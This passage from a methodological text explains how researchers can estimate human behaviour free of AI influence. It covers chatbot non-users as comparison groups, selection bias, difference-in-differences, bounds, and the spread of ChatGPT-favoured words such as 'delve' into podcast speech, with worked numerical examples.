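Suppose a detector flags 4% of a forum's posts and wrongly flags 1% of human ones. If it catches 80% of AI text, the true share of AI posts is 3 ÷ 79, or about 4%. If it catches only 15%, as Binoculars did outside English, the true share is 3 ÷ 14, or about 21%. In a large language, researchers can measure the false-positive rate on posts from before 2022. In a small one, those posts may include machine translations, so researchers need a sample that fluent speakers have confirmed as human.

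Machine translation needs its own test. In *Human vs Machine Translation Detection*, Yemanberhan, Mitra and Eiselen (2026) asked three leading AI models, including GPT-5, to tell human from machine translations. Without examples, the models identified between 14% and 46% of the machine translations in Swahili. Classifiers trained for the task did better, especially on passages of several sentences, where their average accuracy across the two kinds of text was 62% to 84% in Swahili and 80% to 97% in Afrikaans. Guessing would give 50%. But the tests in these two languages used only translation systems the classifiers were trained on. The researchers also tested unfamiliar systems in English and Spanish, and the classifiers missed more of those translations.

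Even a community with no AI text may have lost members to AI. A researcher should compare its number of contributors, share of newcomers and mix of topics with those from before 2022. If beginners have left, as they seem to have done on Stack Overflow, the remaining posts come from a different group of people than before.

The last check, which Kreitmeir and Raschky used for the Italian ban, is to run the whole comparison on an earlier period, such as 2019 to 2021. If an effect appears then too, the researcher needs a different comparison group, no matter how little AI the current group uses.

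## Using people who do not use AI, and correcting for selection

Comparison groups in another country or language community often have different laws, prices and schools from the people they stand in for. Non-users in a country where AI is common don't have that drawback, and there are still many of them. *Why don’t people use chatbots?* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 American adults in February 2026, in which 51% said they never use a chatbot. But most of these people stayed away for reasons other than a ban or company restriction, and those reasons may also affect the behaviour a researcher wants to measure.

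### Who the non-users are

Age makes the largest difference. Among Americans aged 65 and over, 77% never use chatbots, compared with 34% of those under 30.

Use of generative AI also differs by education, mainly between people with and without higher education. In Eurostat's 2025 data for the 27 EU countries, 49.0% of people with higher education used generative AI, compared with 25.7% of those who had finished secondary school and 22.3% of those with less schooling. These figures come from *Who uses generative AI* (2026), a working paper by Eurofound, the EU agency that studies living and working conditions, as reported in Watanabe's *Is the education gap in generative AI use smaller than the internet's* (2026).

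Watanabe's study compares this gap with the gap in internet use when the internet was new. For each country, Watanabe looked for a year in which the share of people using the internet was within 5 points of the share using AI in 2025. Sixteen of 35 countries had such a year. In those countries, the median gap between people with high and low education was 28.6 points for AI and 56.4 points for the internet.

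The size of the difference is uncertain. Many more Europeans have degrees now, and when Watanabe chose the years in two ways that accounted for education levels, AI's gap was only 10 or 11 points smaller than the internet's, in seven or eight countries. The sixteen countries also exclude most of northern and western Europe, where the internet spread early. Still, AI non-users in these countries are probably less unusual in their education than internet non-users were at a similar level of use.

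AI use varies even more sharply by occupation. Henseke (2026), in *From Exposure to Adoption*, used the 2024 survey of European workers that found so little AI use in Bosnia-Herzegovina, and ranked occupations by how much of their work AI could speed up. In the lowest fifth, 1.5% of workers used AI at work, compared with nearly 25% in the highest fifth.

Users and non-users differ even within the same job. Between November 2023 and January 2024, Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 18,000 Danish workers in eleven occupations where ChatGPT could save time (*The unequal adoption of ChatGPT exacerbates existing inequalities among workers*, 2024). Overall, 41% had used it for work, with rates from 65% among marketing professionals to 12% among financial advisers. Women were 16 percentage points less likely to have used it than men in the same occupation. Among colleagues in the same workplace with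 similar tasks, the gap was still 12 points.

Non-users also spend their time differently. For *Attention to Non-Adopters*, Zhou, Gligorić and colleagues (2025) asked 230 Americans which tasks mattered most to them. Non-users were over four times as likely as users to choose physical tasks, and 60% more likely to choose caring for others. It seems more likely that people who spend their days on physical work and care have less use for a chatbot than that using AI changed the users' priorities.

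Zhou and colleagues recruited their non-users online and included anyone who uses a chatbot no more than once every couple of months. People who have never used a chatbot are hard to find online. Only about 5% of American online crowdworkers had never used one, although 66% of Americans had never used ChatGPT in June 2025. Those crowdworkers are also unusual, since they do paid tasks on the internet but have never tried a chatbot. To study people who have never used one, a researcher needs a sample drawn from the whole population, for example through a postal or face-to-face survey.

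The questions also need to separate people who have never used AI from people who have stopped. Eurostat counts anyone who has not used AI in the last three months as a non-user. In Denmark, more than half of the workers had used ChatGPT at some point, but only 34% had used it in the last two weeks. People who have stopped may keep habits they picked up from AI, as Italian programmers may have done during the ChatGPT ban.

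### Why they do not use it

Most non-users say they have no need for AI, but the other answers depend heavily on how the survey asks the question. Eurostat's *Use of artificial intelligence by individuals* (2026) asked people for one main reason. Spain's statistics office, INE, let them give several. Gottfried and colleagues asked about each of five reasons, and the table combines the "major" and "minor" answers.

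| Reason | Eurostat, main reason | INE, any reason | Gottfried and colleagues, major or minor |
|---|---|---|---|
| No need or no interest | 64% | 67% | 83% |
| Privacy or security | 7% | 44% | 79% |
| Not knowing how to use it | 14% | 43% | 55% |
| Not knowing that it exists | 9% | 25% | Not asked |
| Distrust of its accuracy | Not reported | Not reported | 76% |

The share of people who cite privacy as a reason ranges from 7% to 79% across the surveys. It is much higher when people can give several reasons than when they can give only one. The surveys also cover different countries, but that alone is unlikely to explain the range.

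There is little evidence on whether cost keeps people from using AI, partly because researchers seldom ask about it. In *An Empirical Study of Generative AI Adoption in Software Engineering* (2025), 38 engineers explained why they used no generative AI at work. Fewer than 10% of the answers concerned high costs, compared with 23% for lack of skills or time and 21% for lack of need. Richer households were the main users of AI in 22 EU countries, according to Euronews (2026), but they also tend to contain more graduates and office workers.

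A few people avoid AI on principle. In *A survey of generative AI adoption and perceived productivity among scientists* (2025), scientists who write code gave ethical reasons for not using it, most often its environmental impact and the conduct of the companies that make it. Others would use AI if they could. Among Danish workers who thought ChatGPT could halve the time a task took but did not plan to use it, 42% said they needed training and 36% said their employer restricted its use.

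A person's reason for not using AI affects how well they can stand in for a user. Someone who sees no need for a writing tool may write very little, so their writing habits are a poor guide to those of users. A worker whose employer forbids ChatGPT is a better choice, because the employer made the decision. Such workers are concentrated in fields that handle sensitive information, such as finance and law, and they may use AI at home. A researcher can address these problems by comparing them with users in the same occupation and asking about home use. Scientists who object to AI's energy use may work much like their colleagues, but they would be an unsuitable comparison group for a study of travel or shopping.

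### Selection bias

Selection bias is the gap between what non-users do and what users would have done without AI:

selection bias = non-users' behaviour now − users' behaviour now without AI

Take again the share of people who turn first to another person with a personal problem, with new invented figures. Suppose it is 44% among AI users and 45% among non-users, and assume for now that AI has not influenced the non-users through other people. The similar figures suggest that AI has hardly changed whom people confide in. But the observed difference combines two things:

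users now − non-users now = effect of AI on users − selection bias

The difference of −1 point could mean that AI lowered the share by 1 point and there is no selection bias. It could also mean that AI lowered it by 11 points and the bias is −10, because non-users are older and more of them live alone. AI could even have raised the share by 9 points, if the bias is +10. A larger survey would measure the 44% and the 45% more precisely, but it would not show which explanation is right. Choosing between them requires other data or an assumption about how the two groups would compare without AI.

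### Weighting by recorded traits

Researchers usually start by making the group of non-users resemble the users in every recorded trait. Matching pairs each user with a similar non-user, while weighting counts some non-users more heavily than others. Both methods assume that, without AI, users and non-users with the same recorded traits would behave alike. Both also require some non-users with each combination of those traits found among the users.

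Suppose that 80% of users but only 30% of non-users are young, and that the share who confide in another person is 52% among young non-users and 42% among older ones. The unweighted average for non-users is:

(0.3 × 52) + (0.7 × 42) = 45%

With the users' mix of ages, it becomes:

(0.8 × 52) + (0.2 × 42) = 50%

If users would have been at 55% without AI, weighting by age removes half the bias. The rest comes from differences between young users and young non-users.

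This correction needs enough young non-users, and some groups have few left. In fifteen of Watanabe's countries, the median rate of AI use among students was 85.5%. At that rate, each non-user would have to represent about six users, and a student who avoids AI when most others use it is probably unusual in other ways.

Comparing young users with older non-users avoids the shortage of young non-users, but weighting by income or education can't make the two groups alike. A retiree who has been married for forty years and a 22-year-old who has just left home may have the same income and the same degree. Income and education also explain little of the age gap in AI use. In *Generative AI Practices, Literacy, and Divides* (2025), an Italian survey, the odds of using a chatbot among people aged 65 and over were about 0.11 times those of people aged 18 to 24, and still only 0.15 times in a fuller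 model that included income and education.

Weighting by education alone can match the wrong people. In Czechia, 47% of people with low education use AI, compared with 35% of the whole population. This is probably because surveys record the highest level of education a person has completed, so teenagers still at school count as having little education. Weighting that ignored age would use pensioners who left school early to represent these teenagers.

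Most surveys don't measure some relevant traits, such as ability. Humlum and Vestergaard linked their survey to government registers from 2022 and found that workers who later used ChatGPT had earned slightly more than others in the same occupation, even though they were younger and less experienced. They conclude that more able workers were more likely to take it up. Earnings are only a rough substitute for ability, but ChatGPT could not have caused this difference in earnings, because it dated from before nearly all use of the tool.

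### Subtracting the earlier gap

Old records of the same people make it possible to estimate the bias directly. The researcher divides people by whether they use AI now, then looks up how the two groups behaved in 2022. Suppose that 58% of today's users and 48% of today's non-users confided in another person then. If the 10-point gap would have remained without AI, the users' uninfluenced level is:

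non-users now + (users in 2022 − non-users in 2022) = 45 + (58 − 48) = 55%

This is the difference-in-differences calculation, with non-users in place of the comparison country, so it also removes lasting differences in unrecorded traits such as ability. But it assumes parallel trends, which is doubtful when the groups differ in age. A person who was 19 in 2022 is 23 in 2026 and may have left home, found a partner and started work, while little may have changed for someone who was 70. Even without AI, the share of people who confide in others would probably have changed differently among the young than among the old.

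One solution is to compare users and non-users of the same age, since they are going through the same stage of life. Where too few young non-users are left, a researcher can instead measure how the gap between young and old changed as an earlier group went from 19 to 23, and subtract that change as well. This assumes that growing up has the same effect in both periods. The period from 2018 to 2022 might be a poor guide because it includes the pandemic, when many young people stayed at home.

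Parallel trends can also fail because of what leads people to start using AI. For example, a person may start talking to a chatbot because a close friend has moved away. A record from just after the friend left would show her rarely confiding in others, although she might have made new friends without AI. Studies of job training face a similar problem. Fenaroli (2026), in *A Joint Analysis of Sensitivity to Anticipation and Parallel Trends Violations*, recounts a 1978 finding that people's earnings fell just before they enrolled in training programmes. Part of such a fall is temporary, so earnings would have recovered somewhat without training.

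Trends at work may also differ between AI users and non-users. Henseke warns that people in occupations already becoming more digital, or in firms investing in new ways of working, may both adopt AI and see their tasks change for reasons unrelated to AI. Subtracting the gap that existed in 2022 would not remove this difference in trends.

### Bounds and sensitivity analysis

When no single assumption is convincing, a researcher can report a range. The widest range assumes only that AI has not influenced the non-users. For example, 64% of Europeans aged 16 to 24 use generative AI, so researchers can observe uninfluenced behaviour only in the other 36%. If 52% of those non-users confide in another person, they make up 0.36 × 52% = 18.7% of the age group. Without AI's influence, anywhere from none to all of the users might confide in someone, which would add between 0 and 64 percentage points.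 The share of all young people who would confide in someone without AI's influence is therefore between 18.7% and 82.7%.

The width of this range always equals the share of people who use AI. Only 7% of Europeans aged 65 to 74 use it, so if 42% of the non-users in that age group confide in another person, the range runs from 39.1% to 46.1%. This makes it easy to estimate how older people behave without AI influence, but AI is more likely to have changed the behaviour of young people.

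Further assumptions narrow the range. If a researcher assumes that young users would have been at least as likely as young non-users to confide in another person, the lower limit for all young people rises from 18.7% to 52%. The upper limit stays the same.

Sensitivity analysis starts from the difference-in-differences estimate and asks how much unequal trends could change it. Fenaroli describes a method that Manski and Pepper introduced in 2018 and Rambachan and Roth extended in 2023. The researcher finds the largest amount by which the two groups' trends diverged in any earlier period, then assumes that later divergences were at most M times as large. Suppose that before 2022, the gap between future users and future non-users never changed by more than 1 point in a year. Over the four years to 2026, the error could then be as large as 4 × M points:

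| M | Users' uninfluenced level |
|---|---|
| 0 (parallel trends) | 55% |
| 1 | 51% to 59% |
| 2 | 47% to 63% |

The actual share among users is 44%, so the conclusion that AI lowered it holds until M reaches 2.75. The share they would have had without AI is much less certain, with a range of 8 percentage points even if trends diverged no faster than before.

Researchers cannot tell from the data which value of M is right. Fenaroli gives a simple model in which 1 is large enough. In it, an administrator assigns people to training because of a temporary fall in earnings, and part of the fall carries over from each period to the next. If half of it carries over, each period's divergence is half the previous one. The model suits people who turn to AI after a temporary setback, but not a comparison between young and old. The earlier records of someone who is now 22 come from their school years,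 before the changes that make young adults' lives diverge from those of older people. A researcher who compares these groups should allow for values of M well above 1.

### How the bias grows with adoption

As more people adopt AI, the remaining non-users become less typical of the population. A simple model with hypothetical figures shows how quickly this can happen.

Give each person a score for how inclined they are to adopt AI, and assume that these scores follow a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. When a share p of the population uses AI, the users are the people with the highest scores, above a threshold z. The average score among everyone below the threshold is −φ(z)/(1 − p), where φ(z) is the height of the bell curve at z. Now assume that the score has a correlation of 0.3 with the behaviour of interest, so that on average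 a person one standard deviation higher on the score is 0.3 standard deviations higher on the behaviour. Without any AI influence, non-users then fall below the population average by:

0.3 × φ(z)/(1 − p)

At 20% adoption, z is 0.84 and φ(z) is 0.280, which gives 0.3 × 0.280 ÷ 0.8 = 0.105 standard deviations. The last column of the table gives the size of the selection bias, defined above as the gap between non-users and users.

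| Share who use AI | Non-users below the population average | Non-users below users without AI |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.105 | 0.525 |
| 50% | 0.239 | 0.479 |
| 80% | 0.420 | 0.525 |
| 95% | 0.619 | 0.651 |

If the behaviour is time spent with friends, with a standard deviation of 4 hours a week, non-users' average would be about 25 minutes below the population average at 20% adoption and about two and a half hours below it at 95%.

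As adoption rises, the gap between non-users and users changes much less than the error in the population average. At 20% adoption, non-users misrepresent only the fifth of the population that uses AI, but at 95% they misrepresent almost everyone. This growing error matters most to researchers who want a figure for a whole population, because estimates for users alone have a large bias from the start.

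Applying the model separately to each age group, with the same correlation of 0.3, also shows why age is difficult to handle. At 64% adoption, non-users aged 16 to 24 would be 0.31 standard deviations below the average for their age. At 7% adoption, those aged 65 to 74 would be only 0.04 below theirs. Older non-users are therefore typical of older people but not of young people, and young non-users are not typical of young people either.

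The correlation of 0.3 is an assumption. The real correlation would vary with the behaviour and could change over time. It might be close to zero for a behaviour unrelated to the reasons people avoid AI. The model also assumes that people adopt AI strictly in order of their scores. If some people with high scores don't use AI because their employer forbids it, non-users as a group are less unusual than the model predicts.

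### Following the same people

When a survey questions new people each year, researchers can mistake selection for drift. If adoption rises from 50% to 80% in the model, the average among non-users falls by 0.18 standard deviations, although nobody's behaviour has changed, because the highest-scoring non-users have started using AI and left the group. Researchers who follow the same people can avoid this error by measuring drift only among those who were non-users in both years.

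Repeated measurements of the same people also show when each person started using AI and how their behaviour was changing beforehand. *Characteristics of ChatGPT users from Germany* (Kacperski, Ulloa and colleagues, 2025), for example, tracked the web activity of 1,376 Germans over ChatGPT's first eleven months. A researcher who knows these dates can compare early adopters with people who had not yet started but later did. Late adopters are probably more like early adopters than people who never adopt are, but the comparison still requires parallel trends until the late adopters start.

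In the United States, this group of future users may be fairly small. Only 5% of the non-users whom Gottfried and colleagues surveyed thought they were very likely to start using a chatbot within a year, and another 16% thought it somewhat likely. Together they make up about 11% of all adults. People's expectations don't reliably predict what they will do, and most of the other non-users may never become users.

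People also leave long-running studies, and those who leave may differ from those who stay. An older person may move into a care home, and a student may stop answering after changing address. Rathnayake, Negi and colleagues (2024), in *Difference-in-Differences with Sample Selection*, show that analysing only people present at both dates generally gives the wrong average effect if dropping out is related to the behaviour. This can happen even when dropping out is unrelated to who received the treatment. They calculate bounds on the average effect for people who would have stayed in the study with or without the treatment. The bounds need parallel trends within that group and an assumption about how the treatment affects dropping out.

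Once someone adopts AI, even a complete record of their behaviour no longer shows how they would behave without it. The last measurement before adoption goes out of date. To update it, the researcher has to assume that the person would have changed by the same amount as people who still don't use AI. If nearly all young people adopt AI, the researcher has to estimate that change from a small and unusual group of their peers or from older people at a different stage of life.

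## Checking whether AI influence reaches non-users

The corrections for selection all assume that AI has not influenced non-users' behaviour. But people who have never used a chatbot may work with others who use one all day, read text written by AI, and follow rules that a school made in response to it. If any of this changes what non-users do, neither weighting nor old records will remove the resulting error.

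### The no-interference assumption

Statisticians call the assumption no interference: one person's use of AI does not change another person's behaviour. To state it exactly, write Y(d, p) for a person's average behaviour, where d is 1 if she uses AI and 0 if she doesn't, and p is the share of other people who use it. Uninfluenced behaviour is Y(0, 0). In a country where half the population uses AI, a researcher who studies non-users observes Y(0, 0.5). No interference means that the two are equal, and spillover is the amount by which they differ:

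spillover = Y(0, p) − Y(0, 0)

Difference-in-differences does not remove spillover. It treats the whole change among non-users since 2022 as drift, so any spillover in that change shifts the estimate of uninfluenced behaviour by the same amount. In the earlier example, 44% of users and 45% of non-users now turn first to another person with a problem. Adding the 10-point gap from 2022 to the non-users' 45% gave an estimate of 55% for users without AI influence. The table shows how spillover would alter that estimate.

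| Spillover on non-users | Non-users without AI | Users without AI | True effect on users |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 points | 48% | 58% | −14 points |
| None | 45% | 55% | −11 points |
| +3 points | 42% | 52% | −8 points |

If AI shifts non-users' behaviour in the same direction as users', as happens when non-users copy users, the estimate of uninfluenced behaviour will be too close to how users behave now, and the effect of AI will look too small. If non-users react against AI, for example by making a point of talking to friends, the estimate will be too far from how users behave now, and the effect will look too large.

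### How influence can reach a non-user

AI influence can most obviously reach non-users through conversation. A user may pick up a phrase, an opinion or a way of planning a task from a chatbot and pass it on to someone who has never used one.

AI-written text can reach non-users without personal contact. A biologist who avoids chatbots, for example, still reads abstracts that language models have processed. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) cites estimates that language models had processed at least 13.5% of biomedical abstracts from 2024, and had modified about 22% of the content of computer science papers by September of that year.

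Search engines create a third route when they put an AI-written answer above the list of results, which most measures of AI use miss.

Finally, AI can change what people expect of each other. *Generative AI in Higher Education* (2025), a survey at an elite college, found that students on average thought 65.2% of their peers regularly used generative AI for schoolwork, close to the actual 61.6%. Adoption ranged from 53% to 81% across groups of students, and students in groups with more users gave higher estimates. Non-users who believe that most of their classmates have help from AI may change how hard they work, even if they never see AI text.

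Non-users may also get less help from their peers. *All Roads Lead to ChatGPT* (2025) interviewed 17 computing students at seven North American universities and concluded that students were turning to AI instead of each other, which weakened peer support for users and non-users alike. Seventeen interviews can't show how common this is, but they describe an influence that would be invisible in the text non-users write. Similarly, experienced Stack Overflow users may have answered fewer questions because fewer people were there to read the answers.

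### ChatGPT's words in podcasts

Most of the evidence on indirect influence concerns the words that early versions of ChatGPT overused. Finding these words in written text is weak evidence of such influence, since a chatbot may have written the text. *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) therefore examines speech. The 2026 version covers 737,083 hours of conversation from 824,634 English-language podcast episodes. It includes only episodes that a classifier, trained on human ratings of hesitations and repetitions, labelled as spontaneous.

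To find which words ChatGPT overuses, the researchers asked several GPT models to polish texts written by people and recorded which words became more common. "Delve" ranked first. To estimate how often podcast speakers would have said "delve" without ChatGPT, they used a synthetic control, a weighted average of other words' frequencies that had closely tracked the frequency of "delve" over the six years before ChatGPT's release. They chose the comparison words from those that ChatGPT neither overuses nor underuses, and excluded the 20 words closest in meaning to the word under study.

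The method also makes a no-interference assumption, but about words instead of people. It assumes that ChatGPT hasn't changed how often speakers use the comparison words. Yakura and colleagues say they can't guarantee this, but argue that any remaining difference between the words ChatGPT favours and neutral words would still reflect ChatGPT's preferences. That is reasonable as evidence of influence, but less helpful for estimating how often speakers would have used the words without ChatGPT.

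The table shows how far the use of "delve" was above or below its synthetic control.

| Podcasts | 13 to 18 months after ChatGPT's release | Last six months of data, to April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | +44% | −15% |
| Education | +32% | −11% |
| Business | +31% | −30% |
| Sample across all categories | +9% | −35% |

In science and technology podcasts, the 95% confidence interval for the rise in "delve" runs from 22% to 63%. When the researchers repeated the calculation for 100 comparison words, none showed as strong a departure. In sports podcasts, "delve" declined slightly over the same months.

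Of the 36 words ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common in science and technology podcasts relative to their controls, 13 of them clearly. The median word in this group peaked at about 50% above its control, but a peak tends to overstate the effect. The average change in trend over the first 18 months adds up to a rise of only about 11%.

Use of "delve" began to fall around mid-2024, though words such as "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" stayed common. People may have started to avoid "delve" once it became known as a sign of AI writing, or they may have met it less often because newer models dropped it. When GPT-3.5 revised scientific abstracts, it raised the odds that an abstract contained "delve" about 380-fold, while GPT-5 slightly lowered them. Han (2026) points out in *When the Feature Pool Goes Algorithmic* that both changes happened at about the same time, so the podcast data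 can't show which explanation is right.

Avoiding a word because it sounds like AI is also an effect of AI. This matters for a comparison group because a non-user who has read an article about "delve" can avoid the word as easily as a user can. If avoidance explains the recent figures, speech from early 2024 contains the word more often than it would have without AI, and speech from 2026 contains it less often. At some point in between, the frequency matched the level expected without AI, even though AI was influencing speakers the whole time.

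### Cause or amplifier

Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025), in *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, found a similar rise but drew a more cautious conclusion. They collected 22.1 million words from 17 science and technology podcasts, with equal numbers of episodes from each show before and after 2022. The frequency of twenty words associated with AI rose by a weighted average of about 23%, while that of their synonyms rose by about 3%, which is within the range of chance. Among the twenty, "surpass" and "boast" more than doubled in frequency, but "realm" and "crucial" became significantly rarer. "Delve" rose by 47%, but it is so uncommon in speech that the rise was not statistically significant.

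Anderson and colleagues note that many of these words were already becoming more common before 2022, so AI may have amplified an existing trend. They acknowledge that the same pattern might have appeared without AI, and they do not estimate what speakers would have said in that case. Their totals also depend heavily on Lex Fridman's show, whose longer recent episodes raised its share of the words from about 21% to 31%. That shift towards one host and his guests could change how often some words appear, even without any influence from ChatGPT.

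The disagreement is about how much of a rise to remove when estimating uninfluenced behaviour. Suppose speakers used a word 10 times per million words in 2022 and use it 15 times per million now. If the word would have stayed at 10 without AI, AI influence accounts for the whole rise of 5, but if it was already spreading and would have reached 13, AI influence accounts for only 2.

Yakura and colleagues' design deals with much of this, because it compares words that were already rising with controls that were rising too. They also repeated the analysis as if ChatGPT had been released on each of 28 earlier dates. The average change in trend for the words ChatGPT favours most was almost exactly zero for those dates, and clearly positive only for the actual release date.

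A word's natural spread is often slow at first and then fast, so a word about to take off could have grown faster than its control even without ChatGPT. The people whose ratings helped to train ChatGPT may also have preferred words that were coming into fashion. But it would be quite a coincidence if many such words took off within months of ChatGPT's release. The causal reading is therefore better supported for the group of words as a whole than for particular words, some of which amplification may well explain.

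Neither study shows that the influence reached non-users, because neither records which speakers used AI. Suppose about 40% of the speakers on science and technology podcasts used ChatGPT. A 44% average rise in "delve" could mean that everyone said it 44% more often, or that users said it 110% more often and non-users did not change (0.40 × 110 = 44). Anderson and colleagues say that stronger evidence would require following speakers over time and recording both their AI use and their exposure to AI language.

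Even the evidence from spontaneous speech is somewhat uncertain, because the classifier was only about 90% accurate. If one in ten of the remaining episodes were scripted, and "delve" became four times as common in those, its overall frequency would rise by 30% even if people used it no more often in unscripted speech.

### From a chatbot to a conversation

Experiments avoid the problem of unknown exposure because researchers choose which words people encounter. Yakura and colleagues had 496 people play a guessing game with a chatbot, which described pictures and consistently used one word from a pair of synonyms, such as "mug" and "cup". After three minutes of unrelated puzzles, the participants described new pictures aloud without the chatbot. They used a given word 58% of the time if the chatbot had used it and 23% if the chatbot had used its synonym. Only 15 participants noticed anything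 about the chatbot's vocabulary, so asking people whether AI has affected how they speak is unlikely to reveal much.

Every participant talked to a chatbot, so the 36-point difference is between hearing one word and hearing its alternative. Hearing "mug" makes people say "mug" more often, and hearing "cup" makes them say it less often. If the two effects are equally strong, each shifts the use of a word by about 18 points compared with no chatbot. Participants were tested within minutes of the conversation, and 96% had used AI chatbots before.

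*Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams* (Riedl, Savage and Zvelebilova, 2024) tested whether AI wording carries over into conversation with another person. In the first experiment, 97 people answered customer complaints with help from ChatGPT, which the researchers had instructed to be either warm or formal. Each participant then discussed the task face to face with an interviewer who did not know which version the participant had used. An average utterance contained 3.00 words from the participant's own exchange with ChatGPT and 2.79 from exchanges with the other version, which is the overlap the shared task would produce anyway. The carry-over is therefore about one extra word in every five utterances, which is small but probably not due to chance.

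In the second experiment, 20 teams of three or four people solved a puzzle by video call while a recorded voice, introduced as an AI, interrupted with comments. When the voice had just named an object, the share of mentions that used its term was 6 percentage points higher than for objects it had not just named. The difference was 15 points when the voice sounded human and gave useful hints. Most participants did not see the AI as a teammate, so people can adopt an AI's terms without seeing it as one.

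Riedl and colleagues call these effects spillover because they appear in conversation between people. But everyone whose speech they measured had been exposed to the AI's words directly, so the effects are not spillover in the sense used here. The interviewers in the first experiment were the closest to non-users, and nobody tested whether they began to talk like ChatGPT.

That second step would probably be weaker than the first. If a listener responded to a person's word choice as strongly as Yakura's participants responded to the chatbot's, a 36-point difference in the user's speech would become a difference of about 13 points (0.36 × 0.36) in the listener's. People seldom repeat chosen words so deliberately in ordinary conversation, although they do keep talking to each other for years. Yakura and colleagues simulated the spread of a word through a network of 2,000 speakers and found that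 it reached people with no link to the AI. But they had programmed the speakers to copy their neighbours, so the simulation shows how AI influence could reach non-users without measuring how much of it does.

### Studies that separate users from non-users

Workplace and publication data come closer to comparing users with non-users. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025) describes an experiment that gave randomly chosen employees access to Microsoft's Copilot. If colleagues' use affected employees without access, the gap between the two groups might differ in teams where many people had Copilot. The researchers found no significant difference, but even in the teams with more access, only 37% of close colleagues had Copilot on average, and the researchers say the experiment may have been unable to detect effects on whole teams. Even equal gaps would not rule out spillover, because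 it could shift both groups by the same amount.

*GenAI-Assisted Writing and Academic Performance* (Filimonovic, Rutzer and Wunsch, 2025) followed 107,418 social and behavioural scientists. It classed scientists as AI-assisted if words typical of ChatGPT became more common in their titles and abstracts after its release. By 2025, these scientists were publishing 72% more than expected from the trend among similar scientists whose use of such words had not increased.

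AI-assisted authors also gained coauthors, and these joint papers could have raised the comparison authors' output. If they raised it by 5%, for example, the true increase among AI-assisted authors would be 1.72 × 1.05 − 1, or 81%. The classification is also uncertain, because someone who uses AI only to write code falls into the comparison group, while a non-user whose coauthor polishes their abstracts with ChatGPT may count as AI-assisted.

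### Testing a comparison group

A researcher can look for spillover by comparing non-users in places with different levels of adoption. Suppose that since 2022, the share of non-users who confide in another person has fallen by 2 percentage points where 20% of people use AI and by 5 points where 60% do. If spillover grows in proportion to adoption, each additional 10 points of adoption lowers the share by 0.75 points. Without any AI use, the share would have fallen by 0.5 points because of drift, so spillover accounts for the other 4.5 points of the decline in the high-adoption place.

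Comparing non-users by location requires many places, since any two can differ for many reasons. The comparison should follow the same non-users over time and repeat the calculation for an earlier period, such as 2018 to 2022. It misses any influence that reaches every place equally, such as AI text on national news sites, so finding no difference is weak evidence that non-users are unaffected. Groups within one institution, like the students whose adoption ranged from 53% to 81%, share laws and prices, but they also read much of the same material, so comparing them could miss influence that comes through it.

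Researchers can also compare non-users who have more contact with users to those who have less. A survey can ask how many of a person's household, close friends and immediate colleagues use AI. But people choose their friends, and a non-user surrounded by programmers probably differed from other non-users long before 2022. A better measure is contact that somebody else arranged, such as university room assignments, or contact that dates from before ChatGPT. With data like Filimonovic's, a researcher could identify each comparison author's coauthors from before ChatGPT's release and check whether authors whose old coauthors later adopted AI changed more than the rest.

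An experiment could do this more cleanly by adding one person to Riedl's design. The first participant would work with a chatbot, then talk to a second who has not seen its output, and the researchers would record the second participant's later conversation with a third. Randomly assigning the chatbot's wording would show how much of it reaches someone who never used the chatbot.

The last test is to look for AI-specific markers in the comparison group's own speech, or in writing done under supervision, where a chatbot can't have supplied the words. As with the word lists for forum answers, the researcher needs control words and earlier records from the same people. The test also requires a lot of speech. At the frequencies Anderson and colleagues found after 2022, 500,000 words would include "delve" about twice and all 20 of their words about 110 times in total, still too few to detect a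 20% rise reliably.

Changes between model versions make the markers more informative. Han predicts that when a new model uses a word much more or less than its predecessor, people's use will follow after a delay and change more where exposure is greater. A researcher could choose words that newer models dropped without the public noticing. If non-users took up those words and later gave them up in the same order as the models, indirect exposure would explain the pattern well, and avoidance probably would not.

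Markers can reveal contact with AI language, but they are weak evidence about other behaviour. Han warns that people can come to use the same words without thinking alike, and the reverse is also possible. A non-user may never say "delve" and still have stopped asking classmates for help because the classmates all ask a chatbot. A researcher who wants to know whom people confide in has to run the adoption and contact tests on that behaviour.

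## Computing today's uninfluenced level

A researcher who has a comparison group and knows roughly how exposed it is to AI can compute the uninfluenced level with a few lines of arithmetic. This section uses an invented example about the share of adults who look up their symptoms before they see a doctor. The researcher wants to know the uninfluenced share in the target country and uses a second country for comparison. Nobody in either country was exposed to AI in 2022.

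| | Target country | Comparison country |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 50% | 40% |
| 2026 | 62% | 44% |
| Change | +12 points | +4 points |
| Exposed to AI in 2026 | 60% | 10% |

### The simple estimate

The simple estimate, from difference-in-differences, adds the change in the comparison group to the target's old record. Here that gives 50 + 4 = 54%, compared with 50% from the old record alone and 62% from current data.

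This calculation treats all 4 points of the comparison country's change as drift. But a tenth of the people there are exposed to AI, so some of the change is probably due to AI influence, and adding it to the old record makes the estimate too high.

### Removing the remaining exposure

To separate drift from AI influence, assume that both countries drifted by the same amount, d. Assume also that AI's effect on a country is proportional to the share of people exposed, and that full exposure would have the same effect, e, in both. Then:

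12 = d + 0.6e

4 = d + 0.1e

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives 8 = 0.5e, so e is 16 points. Drift is 4 − (0.1 × 16) = 2.4 points, and the corrected level is 50 + 2.4 = 52.4%. Working back from the current figure gives the same answer, since 62 − (0.6 × 16) = 52.4.

Dividing the difference in changes (8 points) by the difference in exposure (0.5) is common in economics. de Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille (2015), in *Fuzzy Differences-in-Differences*, found that about a tenth of the papers in the *American Economic Review* between 2010 and 2012 used this ratio or a closely related regression. They show that when exposure has also risen in the comparison group, the method requires both parallel trends and an equal average response among the newly exposed people in the two groups.

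In the example, the ratio of 16 equals 1.2 times the effect per exposed person in the target country minus 0.2 times the effect per exposed person in the comparison country. In a country where few people use AI, those who do may be enthusiasts who rely on it heavily. If AI affected users in the comparison country twice as much as users in the target country, the effects would be 40 points and 20 points respectively, drift would be zero and the old record would be exactly right. If it affected them half as much, the uninfluenced level would be 53.3%.

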